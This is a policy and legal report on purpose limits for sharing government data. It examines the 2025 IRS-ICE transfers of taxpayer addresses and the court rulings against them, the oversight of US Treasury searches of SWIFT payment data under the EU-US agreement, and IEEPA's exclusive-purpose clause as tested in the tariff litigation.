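The question first came up on a large scale in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted the addresses of roughly 500,000 men it suspected of failing to register for a possible military draft. A senior IRS lawyer advised that the "more defensible legal position" was that the IRS could not disclose them. The Treasury's general counsel noted that the House had recently voted down a provision to allow such disclosures. He reasoned that the provision would have been unnecessary if the Justice Department could already get the addresses by writing to the IRS.

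But the history is mixed. Edwards pointed to a 1981 Senate Armed Services Committee report stating that section 6103(i)(2) already allowed disclosure of current addresses for draft enforcement. He also found that each of the internal IRS memoranda before the court showed some doubt about the answer. One conceded that "either interpretation can be supported".

Officials were more consistent about immigration. A 1999 internal Treasury memorandum recorded that the IRS wanted Congress to change section 6103 before the IRS gave information to the immigration service. As late as November 2024, a Treasury regulation stated that no federal law authorised the disclosure of tax returns for enforcing immigration laws. The 115 members of Congress add that two senators proposed amendments in 2006 to allow some sharing with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, and that both failed.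 They argue that the amendments would have been superfluous if the criminal exception in section 6103(i)(2) already allowed this sharing. But one of the amendments also covered civil proceedings against immigrants, so it would have changed the law even if the exception already applied.

### The 2025 agreement and the disclosures

By late February 2025, newspapers were reporting that Homeland Security wanted the IRS to give it the addresses of 700,000 people. A later request covered 7.3 million people, according to agency records that the Community Economic Development Center (2026) cited in a Massachusetts lawsuit. According to the complaint, government lawyers had concluded that section 6103 did not permit the IRS to supply addresses for ICE's "removal enforcement packages".

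On 7 April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security signed an agreement that relied on a criminal statute instead. It covered people under investigation for the federal crime of wilfully staying in the country after a final order of removal. The terms followed section 6103(i)(2) closely. For each person, ICE would supply a name and address, the date of the removal order, the tax period, the criminal statute and the reasons for the request, and would identify the officers working on the case. The IRS would review each request and return any that did not meet the requirements. Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026).

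The choice of crime mattered because it covered many of the people ICE wanted to deport anyway. An officer investigating someone for ignoring a removal order needs the same address as an officer sent to carry out the order. If the first officer passes the address to the second, the "solely" clause forbids using it to carry out the removal, but the IRS would have no obvious way of finding out.

In June 2025 (TaxProf Blog, *ICE and the IRS Inadvertent Disclosures Edition*, 2026), ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS ran ICE's file against its own records by computer instead of reviewing the requests one by one. If a name and Social Security number in the file matched a taxpayer's, the IRS sent ICE the taxpayer's address.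 It did not compare the address in ICE's file with the one in its records, and the file's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code. Some entries read "Unknown Address" or "Failed to Provide", and others named a jail with no street address.

The IRS found matches for fewer than 4 percent of the people on the list and disclosed 47,289 addresses, 42,695 of them from this kind of matching. Government lawyers told the court that all the addresses went to one ICE employee. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken that employee about 20 working weeks.

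The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the transfers in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The plaintiffs were a non-profit that gives tax advice to people on low incomes, an association of small businesses and two labour unions. On 21 November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy and barred the IRS from sending ICE more information under section 6103(i)(2) except in strict compliance with it. She thought it unlikely that one person could be personally and directly engaged in some 47,000 criminal matters. She also held that the "specific reason" requirement obliges the IRS to give requests some individual human review, whereas ICE had given the same explanation for every address. Finally, she found that the IRS had dropped its old policy of strict confidentiality without explaining why or considering the taxpayers who had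 relied on it.

### The IRS's declaration and the judge's count

In January 2026 the Treasury told Homeland Security that some of the disclosures had been mistakes. On 11 February the IRS's chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo, described the problem to the courts in a sworn declaration. She estimated that ICE had supplied a potentially incomplete or insufficient address for less than 5 percent of the 47,289 people, or fewer than 2,400. According to Bramwell, the *Washington Post* had reported the story first, citing three people familiar with the matter.

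Two weeks later Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", a much larger number than Romo's (Hussein 2026, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’*). She counted every address that the IRS had sent without first checking that ICE's request contained the taxpayer's address, while Romo counted only the cases in which the address ICE supplied was visibly defective. Most of the 42,695 requests may therefore have included a valid address.

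The judge's figure comes from an order about whether to add Romo's declaration to the evidence while the November injunction was on appeal. There has been no trial, and the figure is not part of a final judgment. Still, a court has found that the IRS broke the law tens of thousands of times, and the IRS itself has admitted a smaller set of errors. There is no comparable finding or admission for Bank Secrecy Act reports.

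### Why the agreement survived and the practice did not

On 24 February 2026, two days before Kollar-Kotelly gave her count, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government in a different case, refusing an injunction to several immigrant and community groups. The groups had sued in March 2025, before the agreement existed, and later challenged it on its face, meaning they asked the court to reject the agreement as written, whatever officials did under it.

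Edwards, who wrote the opinion, largely accepted the government's reading of the statute. An agency may request information other than taxpayer return information, and under the 1978 sentence an address is not taxpayer return information for this purpose, so an agency may request an address. The statute doesn't require the agency to seek anything else as well. It also doesn't require the address in the request to be current, so ICE could send an old address and get a newer one back. Congress required a court order in neighbouring provisions but not in this one. The old IRS manuals did not have the force of law, and the legislative history was too unclear to outweigh the text.

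This is a good argument, and it also explains why an investigator who already has an address would ask for one. But it makes the fugitive provision look odd, since Congress required a judge and a felony warrant there. Edwards answered that the fugitive provision gives access to the whole tax return, while section 6103(i)(2) gives access to much less. That is probably the right reading of the text, although Congress may never have imagined a request for more than a million addresses. Even the government's lawyer acknowledged that sharing on this scale was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026).

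Edwards wrote that the statute does not authorise "freewheeling disclosure", and that the IRS may disclose an address only if the request meets every requirement. The government had assured the court that agencies must make a good-faith effort to supply the last address in their own files, but shortly before the ruling it admitted that the IRS had not been following this rule. Edwards left those failures for another case because the groups had challenged only the agreement.

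That case was the government's appeal against Kollar-Kotelly's injunction. One of its judges, Patricia Millett, had also joined Edwards's opinion. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reported that she asked the government's lawyer at the hearing why Romo's declaration was not simply a description of the policy. If it was, the defective disclosures were the policy's predictable result, and the case for an injunction against the policy was stronger than if they were isolated mistakes.

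On 8 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the injunction. Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion addressed the computer matching, which the court called the "data-exchange procedure", rather than the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways. It did not require ICE to supply any address for the taxpayer, and it did not limit access to the information to people personally and directly engaged in a criminal case. *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*, by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the groups that lost in February, adds a third defect, that ICE could get the data without explaining its relevance. Pillard contrasted the individual review that Congress had required with a "mass, automated review of millions of records at the press of a button", in a passage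 quoted by All Rise News.

The two rulings also differ on whether a court could review the government's conduct. Federal courts review only "final" agency actions, which have legal consequences. In February the court held that the agreement was not a final action, because it only described duties that the statute already imposed. The other ruling held that the computer procedure was a final action, because it departed from the agreement's terms.

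Taken together, the rulings let ICE ask for an address alone, and the IRS must supply it if ICE identifies the taxpayer properly, gives specific reasons and names an investigator who is actually working on the case. The injunction allows such disclosures as long as the IRS notifies the court in advance, which it can do under seal. ICE can't skip these steps for a million people at once. When the government complained that the order would hinder criminal investigations, the judges replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

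The plaintiffs won on requirements that a court could check against a data file. The judges could see whether the request contained an address, and one recipient could not plausibly be investigating 47,000 people. They did not have to decide why ICE wanted the addresses. The 115 members of Congress had argued that the criminal investigations were a pretext for deportation, citing the size of the request and passages about civil removal in the agreement. Pretext would have been much harder to prove, because the government holds most of the evidence about its motives.

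### The addresses already sent

Bloomberg Tax's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Implementation Questioned by Appeals Court* dates the first transfers to August 2025, about three months before Kollar-Kotelly stopped them. Her order could not control what ICE did with the addresses it already had, because ICE was not a party to the case. On 5 February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, copying, using or otherwise acting on the information, but ICE had already had about six months to use it.

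The Treasury has asked Homeland Security to help dispose of any data that the IRS sent in response to incomplete requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Admits to DHS Data Sharing Mistake in Court Filing* (2026). Deleting all of it would remove fewer than 2,400 of the 47,289 addresses, by Romo's estimate. The rest may be hard to trace. The Community Economic Development Center alleges that ICE opened the data to employees who were not working on the criminal investigations. The 115 members of Congress note that, under a follow-up agreement, ICE would store the information in its main file system on immigrants' histories, among other places. No court has yet ruled on how ICE used the addresses, so it is unclear how many led to an arrest or a deportation.

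The government is also appealing the Massachusetts order, the only one that restrains ICE directly. In June 2026 it told the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, that the order was improper and was hindering criminal law enforcement (Sikes 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*). In August it added that the law authorised the disclosures and that the challengers had no standing to sue (Shaw 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The court scheduled oral argument for 7 October 2026. If the government wins, ICE could be free to use the addresses again, even though the IRS probably broke the law by sending them.

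Weaker confidentiality also harms the tax system. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, estimated that it could cost the government $313 billion over a decade as immigrants stopped filing returns. That figure depends on guesses about how people will behave. An injunction can do little to reassure taxpayers who have already seen the IRS send addresses to ICE.

Criminal penalties might deter officials from trying again. They apply only to wilful disclosure, so an official who sincerely misread the statute in the summer of 2025 may have a defence. Pillard's opinion makes that defence harder to use in future, because she wrote that the IRS is "on notice twice over" that the 2025 disclosures were legally inadequate.

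## International payment records: the EU-US agreement on terrorist finance tracking

Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, outside overseers can block the US Treasury's searches of international payment messages before the Treasury passes on anything it finds. In the IRS case, a judge stopped the agency from sending addresses to ICE only after it had sent about 47,000. The two most recent joint reviews of the 2010 EU-US agreement reported no search for a forbidden purpose, although the Treasury twice failed to delete old data on time. But much of the evidence is secret, and the published figures on searches stop in November 2021.

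### From subpoenas to an agreement

Banks in different countries send each other payment instructions over a network run by SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based in Belgium. A typical message gives the names, account numbers and banks of the payer and recipient, along with the amount, currency and date. It often includes addresses, and sometimes a line about what the payment is for. A collection of these messages shows who has been paying whom across borders, though the messages themselves don't move money.

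Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to serve SWIFT with administrative subpoenas, binding orders that an agency issues without going to a judge. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the Treasury was required from the start to use the data only against terrorism. At the time, SWIFT kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so a subpoena served in America could reach the record of a payment from a bank in Madrid to a bank in Vienna.

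The programme stayed secret until June 2006, when the *New York Times* and other American newspapers reported it. To reassure the Europeans, the US government let a person chosen by the EU examine it in 2008 and 2009. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, he found that the programme had effective safeguards for personal data.

On 1 January 2010, SWIFT split its system into a European zone and an American one, which put messages stored only in Europe out of reach of a US subpoena. EU governments had signed an interim agreement to preserve US access, but a new EU treaty had just given the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to bulk data transfers and to the weak legal remedies for Europeans.

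Parliament approved a revised version on 8 July, and it took effect on 1 August 2010. It still allowed bulk transfers, but Europol would check every request for data. An EU official would also be based at the Treasury to scrutinise how the data was used, according to *EU US sign SWIFT terror finance deal* (2010), a summary of a Deutsche Welle report. The Treasury faces no comparable outside check on individual searches of Bank Secrecy Act reports. It probably accepted outside checks in this agreement because it needed the consent of a foreign legislature that had already refused.

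### Europol's check of each request

The Treasury normally asks SWIFT for data once a month, and each request covers four weeks. Requests describe the messages by type and region, so most of the people named in the data are unlikely to be suspected of anything. Before SWIFT sends anything, Europol gets a copy of the request, with supporting documents, and checks that it clearly identifies the data, shows why they are necessary, is as narrow as possible, and does not ask for data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, Europe's common zone for euro transfers.

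Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of national data protection authorities, inspected the first requests and reported in 2011 that they were too abstract for anyone to judge whether they met the agreement's terms. Europol had approved them anyway. Members of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee complained that Europol seemed to be "merely rubber-stamping" the requests, according to PogoWasRight's *EU citizens betrayed by Swift data deal*, a repost of a Finextra article. The supervisors faulted Europol's checking but did not find that the Treasury had used the data for anything other than counter-terrorism.

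The European Commission says the documents supporting the Treasury's requests have since improved, and that many were written in response to Europol's earlier questions. Europol handled 35 requests between January 2016 and November 2018, according to the Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2019), and another 33 in the following three years. It took two days on average and never had to ask the Treasury for more information. The Commission credits the better documents. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if Europol approved requests without properly checking them. The joint review teams, which include EU officials and data protection experts, read the classified papers behind only three requests in the earlier period and two in the later one.

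Europol, which checks the US requests, also has an interest in the outcome, because it receives almost half of the leads from all the searches. In both reports, the Commission wrote that Europol must keep its work with US investigators separate from these checks.

There is better evidence that outside reviewers narrowed the requests. The Treasury evaluates every year which kinds of data it needs, and for 2015, 2016 and 2017 it concluded that it needed everything it was already getting. In 2019 the EU reviewers suggested that it use counts to identify the message types and regions that produced the fewest results. The next published evaluation, for 2019 and 2020, recommended dropping two message types and three jurisdictions. It also recommended adding three jurisdictions because of racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists. These additions fit the agreed purpose, since the agreement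 defines terrorism by acts and intent rather than group membership.

The total number of messages still rose slightly in both periods, because more traffic passed through SWIFT in the categories that the Treasury had requested. The Treasury won't publish the number, arguing that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which message types and regions to avoid. That argument is plausible for a breakdown by region but weaker for a single annual total. Without that total, outsiders can't tell how much data the Treasury receives under requests that are supposed to be "as narrow as possible".

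### What happens when an analyst runs a search

The data arrive on a separate computer network inside the Treasury. Technical controls are meant to prevent any search until the analyst has entered evidence linking the subject to terrorism. The exclusive-purpose clause takes effect here, because an analyst investigating an ordinary drug trafficker should have no such evidence to enter.

The ban on data mining supports the clause. Every search has to begin with a subject, so an analyst can't have the computer pick out unusual payments and then look for a reason to investigate the people behind them. Analysts also can't see payments as they happen or stop them, so any freeze on a designated terrorist's money has to come under another law.

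The Treasury logs each search together with the stated link to terrorism. In 2022 four overseers were checking these entries, three appointed by SWIFT and one by the Commission. They can question an analyst's reasons or block the search outright. They check most searches live and the rest within one working day, and the Treasury does not pass on any results until they have finished. The European Commission published figures for their work in 2019, and the European Commission did so again in 2022:

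| | January 2016 to November 2018 | December 2018 to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 39,020 | 29,807 |
| Average per month | 1,115 | 828 |
| Searches queried by overseers | 645 (1.7%) | 697 (2.3%) |
| Searches blocked | 53 (0.14%) | 114 (0.38%) |

The number of searches fell partly because Treasury staff had to work from home during the pandemic, but overseers blocked more than twice as many as before. The overseers may have become stricter, or the analysts may have become less careful. Either way, the overseers use their power to block searches. FinCEN could not show the same for its five-yearly reviews of agencies' access.

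According to both reports, the overseers blocked these searches because the search terms were too broad, which an overseer can see on the screen. A false reason for a search is harder to spot. For example, an analyst might want to trace a smuggler's money for an ordinary criminal case and also have weak intelligence connecting the smuggler to a terrorist group. The search would look much like a legitimate one, and might even be legitimate, since the agreement requires a link to terrorism but does not require this to be the analyst's only motive. The clause probably works best against searches with no terrorism link at all.

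For part of the period before November 2018, the EU's overseer lacked the necessary US security clearances, so only SWIFT's overseers checked searches in real time. Once his clearances came through, he reviewed the searches he had missed. A later review can catch abuses but not prevent them, and the episode shows that the US government can delay an overseer's work by being slow to grant clearances.

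### The 58,000 leads

European authorities can ask the Treasury to search the data for them if they have reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism. They made 15 such requests in the first six months of the agreement and 508 in the three years to November 2021. The answers to these requests contained 47,845 leads, and the Treasury volunteered another 10,884, for a total of 58,729. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* gives this total as "more than 58,000 investigative leads".

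The total number of leads does not show how many suspects or plots investigators found, and one report from the Treasury can contain many leads. Of the 508 requests, 202 produced no results, although an investigator can take an empty result as a sign that a suspect may be avoiding banks. The Treasury told the reviewers that it often hears nothing from European governments about whether its leads were useful.

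The Commission and the Treasury therefore rely on individual cases to show the programme's value. Some are impressive, including work on the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Barcelona in 2017. But outsiders can't check the cases in any detail, and the officials who compile them are not always careful. Both bodies cite the Vienna attack of November 2020, but the Treasury dates it to February 2020 and the Commission to February 2021.

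The overseers' control also ends once a lead leaves the Treasury. The Treasury tells recipients to keep leads no longer than they need them, but no overseer monitors what police forces do with them. During the later review period, the Treasury sent 132 reports to countries outside the EU. The EU reviewers did not receive a list of those countries, and the agreement does not entitle them to one.

European governments have come to depend on this information. Europol now uses the programme in every terrorist incident in which it exchanges information or supports an investigation. In its 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, the European Commission announced plans for an EU Financial Data Retrieval System to improve the tracking of terrorist money. The EU's reliance on leads from the programme weakens its incentive to suspend the agreement over a breach.

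### Late deletions and messages viewed for seconds

The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless an analyst has extracted them in a search. It has admitted missing this deadline twice. In May 2017 its staff copied several batches of data to faster equipment and forgot to delete them from the old equipment. Nobody noticed until October 2018. The Treasury assured the reviewers that the mistake could not happen again, because it had changed its procedures and given the auditors better monitoring tools.

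The Treasury found a similar problem in September 2020, when it discovered an extra copy of raw data that its staff had accidentally saved while moving files to new storage. SWIFT's auditors had been watching the move. The Treasury had deleted the same data from the searchable database on schedule that March, but the extra copy remained in storage for another six months. The auditors then watched the Treasury delete it and confirmed that there were no backups.

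Both lapses broke the deletion rule, by the Treasury's own account, but neither was misuse, because analysts could not search either copy. The European Commission called the first lapse a "one-time incident" in 2019 and used the same words for the second in 2022. Two similar lapses within a few years suggest that staff tend to lose track of copies when they move a large database. Still, the Treasury found both mistakes and reported them to auditors who could verify the repair. FinCEN, by contrast, could not give its auditors an accurate list of the agencies that held copies of its data.

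Extracted messages are a bigger problem because the five-year limit does not apply to them. A message counts as extracted once an analyst opens it, even if the analyst closes it a few seconds later and never uses it. The overwhelming majority of opened messages are of this kind, and no investigation needs them.

In 2022 the EU reviewers wrote that they had received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes extracted messages. The Treasury had identified none for deletion during the three years under review. It said it was developing software that would return unused messages to the main database, where the five-year limit would apply to them again. Until that works, a stranger's payment that matched a search by chance could stay on file indefinitely. Keeping such messages does not break the exclusive-purpose clause, because nobody is using them for another purpose. But the clause lasts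 only as long as the agreement, and old files would be available for new uses if the two sides changed the terms.

### The 2013 claims about the NSA

These controls apply only to data that the Treasury obtains under the agreement. In September 2013 *Der Spiegel* and the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been targeting SWIFT's network directly. They based their reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. If the claims were true, the NSA could have read the same payment messages with no request to Europol, no overseer and no deletion date.

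The Commission asked the US government for an explanation through consultations under Article 19 of the agreement. On 23 October 2013, before the consultations had ended, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension. The vote was not binding, because Parliament's power to refuse consent to an agreement does not extend to suspending one already in force.

The Commission declined to propose a suspension. It announced on 27 November that the consultations had produced no evidence that the United States had broken the agreement. On the same day it adopted a joint report with the Treasury on the value of the data. The report concluded that keeping the data for less than five years would cause a significant loss of insight into terrorist groups.

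The US government has since repeated its assurance. In the 2022 review, the Treasury stated that no US department or agency had collected payment messages "from the Designated Provider [SWIFT] in the European Union" since August 2010, except as the agreement allows. It added that the government had not used subpoenas to get around the agreement.

The assurance covers every agency, not just the Treasury. Read literally, however, it would not rule out intercepting messages on their way to SWIFT or taking them from a bank's own computers. This gap may be unintentional. The joint reviewers could not find out, because their job is to inspect the Treasury's programme, and on this question they could only record the Treasury's answer. No court or auditor has found that the NSA took the data, so the claim remains an allegation. But the Commission's finding of no evidence does little to clear the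 US government, because it depended on what that government chose to tell the Commission.

### What the reviewers could see, and the gap since 2022

The reviewers had much better access inside the Treasury's programme. In March 2022 the EU team could consult the logs of every search in the period. It spoke to analysts, two of the overseers and SWIFT's auditor. It also selected 20 searches at random for a closer look, none of which broke the agreement.

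Twenty searches is a small sample of 29,807. If one search in twenty had broken the rules, a random sample of that size would have contained no violations about 36 percent of the time. The result is good evidence against widespread abuse but weak evidence against occasional abuse. The Treasury also knew in advance which searches the team would examine, and it withheld some details because they concerned ongoing investigations.

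Team members also had to sign non-disclosure agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and they could read some documents only at the Treasury. Treasury officials read the draft report before publication to remove classified or sensitive information. The team wrote that none of these restrictions had hampered its work. It chose to spend its time on documents rather than on a live demonstration of searches, which the previous team had received.

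Individuals are even less able to check. Any person may ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights under the agreement, but they will not learn whether their payments are in the database. Nobody made such a request to the Treasury in the three years to November 2021, and nobody had brought a claim for redress in the United States since the agreement began. In the IRS case, organisations outside the government learned of the transfers of tax records and sued. A person whose payments an analyst has looked up will probably never know, so the overseers and reviewers have to find and challenge any misuse themselves.

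The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency and one of those reviewers, finished its review of the programme in November 2020. It judged the programme thoughtfully designed and protective of privacy, though its staff recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts. On 27 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, as García Hermida-Van Der Walle (2025) pointed out to the Commission in *Consequences of the Trump administration for data protection and privacy*. That left one member on a board that needs three to function, according to Fortune (2025).

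The joint reviews may have lapsed as well. The agreement calls for regular reviews, and the first six were held between one and a half and just over three years apart. The EU team last visited the Treasury in March 2022, and the Commission appears not to have published a seventh review in the four and a half years since. The overseers may well still be blocking searches every month, but there are no public figures to confirm it.

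## The US emergency economic powers act and its ban on "any other purpose"

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), like the EU-US agreement on payment data, has an exclusive-purpose clause, but the act lets the president choose the purpose. Once he declares a foreign threat, he may freeze foreign-owned property to deal with it, and no outside overseer checks whether the freeze fits the threat. In 2025 a trade court ruled that some of President Trump's tariffs did not serve their declared purpose, but the higher courts decided the case on a different ground. Challengers have had more success with the act's limits on which measures the president may take. Those limits do little to restrain ordinary freezes, because Congress wrote the act to allow them.

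### A wartime law in peacetime

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 after the United States entered the First World War. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) write in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that before then, presidents in a crisis had often acted without legal authority and hoped that Congress would approve afterwards. President Wilson asked Congress for powers in advance. The 1917 act let him cut off trade and communication with the enemy, a term that covered people of any nationality who lived in enemy territory or did business there.

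Section 5(b) of the act went further, letting the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold, and movements of credit or property into and out of the country, even where no enemy was involved. It exempted credit transactions carried out wholly within the United States, but it had no clause limiting the purposes for which he could use these powers. Readers had to infer the purpose from the act's title and the war.

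In March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt used section 5(b) to close every bank in the country and stop a run on deposits and gold. The country was at peace, and most of the transactions he halted were domestic. Three days later Congress approved what he had done and extended the section to any national emergency that a president declared, so the purpose was changed lawfully, but only after the new use. In December 1941, a few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress amended the section again and gave the president power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

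During the Cold War the act became the main legal basis for US sanctions, and presidents relied on emergencies long after the events that had prompted them. On 1 January 1968 President Johnson limited how much American companies could invest abroad, because too many dollars were leaving the country. He cited the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War.

In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports. He cited only ordinary trade laws at first, but after importers sued, his lawyers turned to section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. A specialised appeals court accepted their argument in 1975, in *United States v. Yoshida International*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, suggested that Nixon had avoided naming the act so as not to imply that America's allies were enemies.

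### What Congress changed in 1977

By the mid-1970s, congressional investigators had found that at least one declared emergency had been in force for over four decades. A House committee complained in 1977 that presidents had turned section 5(b) "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted. The committee saw emergencies as rare and brief, and did not want presidents to use them for ordinary, continuing problems.

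In response, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets out how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency. A year later it passed IEEPA to cover the economic powers in peacetime, and restricted the 1917 act to wartime. IEEPA kept much of the old wording but left out the power to take ownership of foreign property and the power to control purely domestic transactions. A Senate committee described what remained as the power "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved".

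Under section 1701(b) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president may use the act's powers only "to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat" for which he has declared a national emergency. The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose", and using them against a new threat requires a new declaration.

The first sentence is less restrictive than it sounds. Under section 1701(a) the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and must concern the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. Almost any serious foreign problem concerns at least one of these. The EU-US agreement defines terrorism, so an overseer can compare a search with the definition. Under IEEPA, however, the president describes the threat, often in the same order that imposes the sanctions, and can easily make the description fit the sanctions.

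The second sentence has probably changed presidents' behaviour more. Under that rule, Johnson could not have used a Korean War emergency in 1968. Presidents now have to declare a separate emergency for each threat, which partly explains why there are so many emergencies. But they can still stretch an old declaration by describing a new target as part of the same threat.

### Declaring an emergency and ending one

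A president who wants to use IEEPA declares a national emergency and names the statutes he intends to rely on. He must consult Congress beforehand whenever possible. He must also report to it on the threat, the measures he is taking and why they are necessary, and report again every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Casey and colleagues note that some experts consider the renewals a formality.

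Congress originally kept a strong check for itself in the 1976 act, which let the House and Senate end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in immigration law, which had allowed the House alone to overturn an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. By the same reasoning, Congress could no longer end an emergency by concurrent resolution.

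In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Since a president is unlikely to sign a resolution ending his own emergency, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In April 2025, for example, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto if all 100 senators vote.

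Kavanaugh thought complaints about this change overlooked other means of pressure. He wrote in his dissent that either chamber can refuse to fund a measure, and that Congress can also press the president through hearings and confirmations. This is true, but a freeze costs the government very little to maintain, because banks carry out most of it. Refusing to fund it would mean cutting the budget of the office that also runs every other sanctions programme.

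### Emergencies that outlast their causes

Presidents had declared 69 national emergencies under IEEPA by 15 January 2024, and 39 were still in effect, according to Casey and colleagues. In February 2026 Kavanaugh said that presidents had invoked the act more than 70 times. The Brennan Center (2021), a policy institute that favours tighter limits on emergency powers, found that IEEPA was the sole or main authority for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976, although presidents had more than 120 emergency powers available.

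These emergencies often last nearly a decade. The oldest, which President Carter declared in November 1979 after Iranians took US embassy staff hostage, is now almost 47 years old. The hostages came home in January 1981, but annual renewals have let later presidents keep using the same emergency in other disputes with Iran.

The targets have also changed. Early orders were mostly aimed at foreign governments. Later ones covered diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, people who threatened the Middle East peace process, computer hackers and, from September 2001, a long list of designated terrorists and their supporters. In July 2025 Trump declared an emergency over Brazil, partly because prosecutors there had charged the former president, Jair Bolsonaro.

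Export controls tested the purpose clause. The Export Administration Act, which let the government restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, was a temporary law that Congress repeatedly allowed to expire. When it lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and kept the controls going under IEEPA. The threat, according to his order, was foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology now that the law had expired. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018, so an ordinary regulatory programme ran on emergency powers for 17 years. This is close to what the House committee had wanted to prevent, though Congress knew about it and tolerated it.

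The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how the clause applies to an asset freeze. In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 Trump declared that any attempt by the court to investigate or prosecute Americans, or the personnel of certain allies, without their governments' consent was an unusual and extraordinary threat. His administration then froze any US assets of the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. Critics call this an attack on judicial independence, but the freeze plainly deals with the threat as Trump defined it, so the purpose clause gives the judges little basis for a challenge. They would have to persuade an American court to reject his definition, and American courts have rarely second-guessed a president's finding of an emergency.

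Congress has mostly accepted how presidents use IEEPA. It never tried to end an emergency declared under the act before 2023, and it has often passed laws directing presidents to use the act for sanctions. The long list of emergencies therefore shows that presidents can satisfy the clause for very different ends, not that they have breached it.

### What it means to "deal with" a threat

In 2025, challenges to Trump's tariffs gave judges a rare chance to say what the purpose clause requires. Trump had imposed two sets of tariffs under IEEPA. One applied to Canada, Mexico and China, and he justified it by the flow of illegal drugs. The other started at 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, and he justified it by the US trade deficit. Five small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs disputes.

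In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), the three judges of the Court of International Trade ruled against both sets of tariffs on 28 May. They held that the worldwide tariffs went beyond the power to regulate imports because they had no limits. Congress had already provided for trade imbalances in section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps a surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days.

The drug tariffs failed for a different reason. The judges wrote that a measure needs a direct link to a threat to "deal with" it. A dam deals with flooding because it holds back the river. A duty on lawful goods from Canada does not stop a smuggler in the same way. The government replied that the tariffs put pressure on foreign governments to arrest traffickers. The judges answered that nearly any use of the act could be justified as pressure, which would give the words "deal with" almost no effect.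 They asked only whether the tariffs dealt with the drug trade, not whether the trade was a real threat, so they could rule without second-guessing the president's judgement about foreign dangers.

This reading would give the clause real force, but it is hard to reconcile with the act's history. Carter's freeze on Iranian assets in 1979 worked indirectly, by giving him something to trade for the hostages, and in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court approvingly described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip". Most sanctions work through pressure. If pressure does not count as dealing with a threat, the act's first use was probably unlawful.

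The trade court's reading may be defensible if the Iran freeze is distinguished from the tariffs. The freeze applied to the property of Iran's government, which was holding the hostages or at least refusing to release them. American importers, who had nothing to do with drug trafficking, paid the tariffs. A court could accept pressure on whoever is responsible for a threat and still reject a burden on everyone who trades with the same country. No higher court has tested this distinction.

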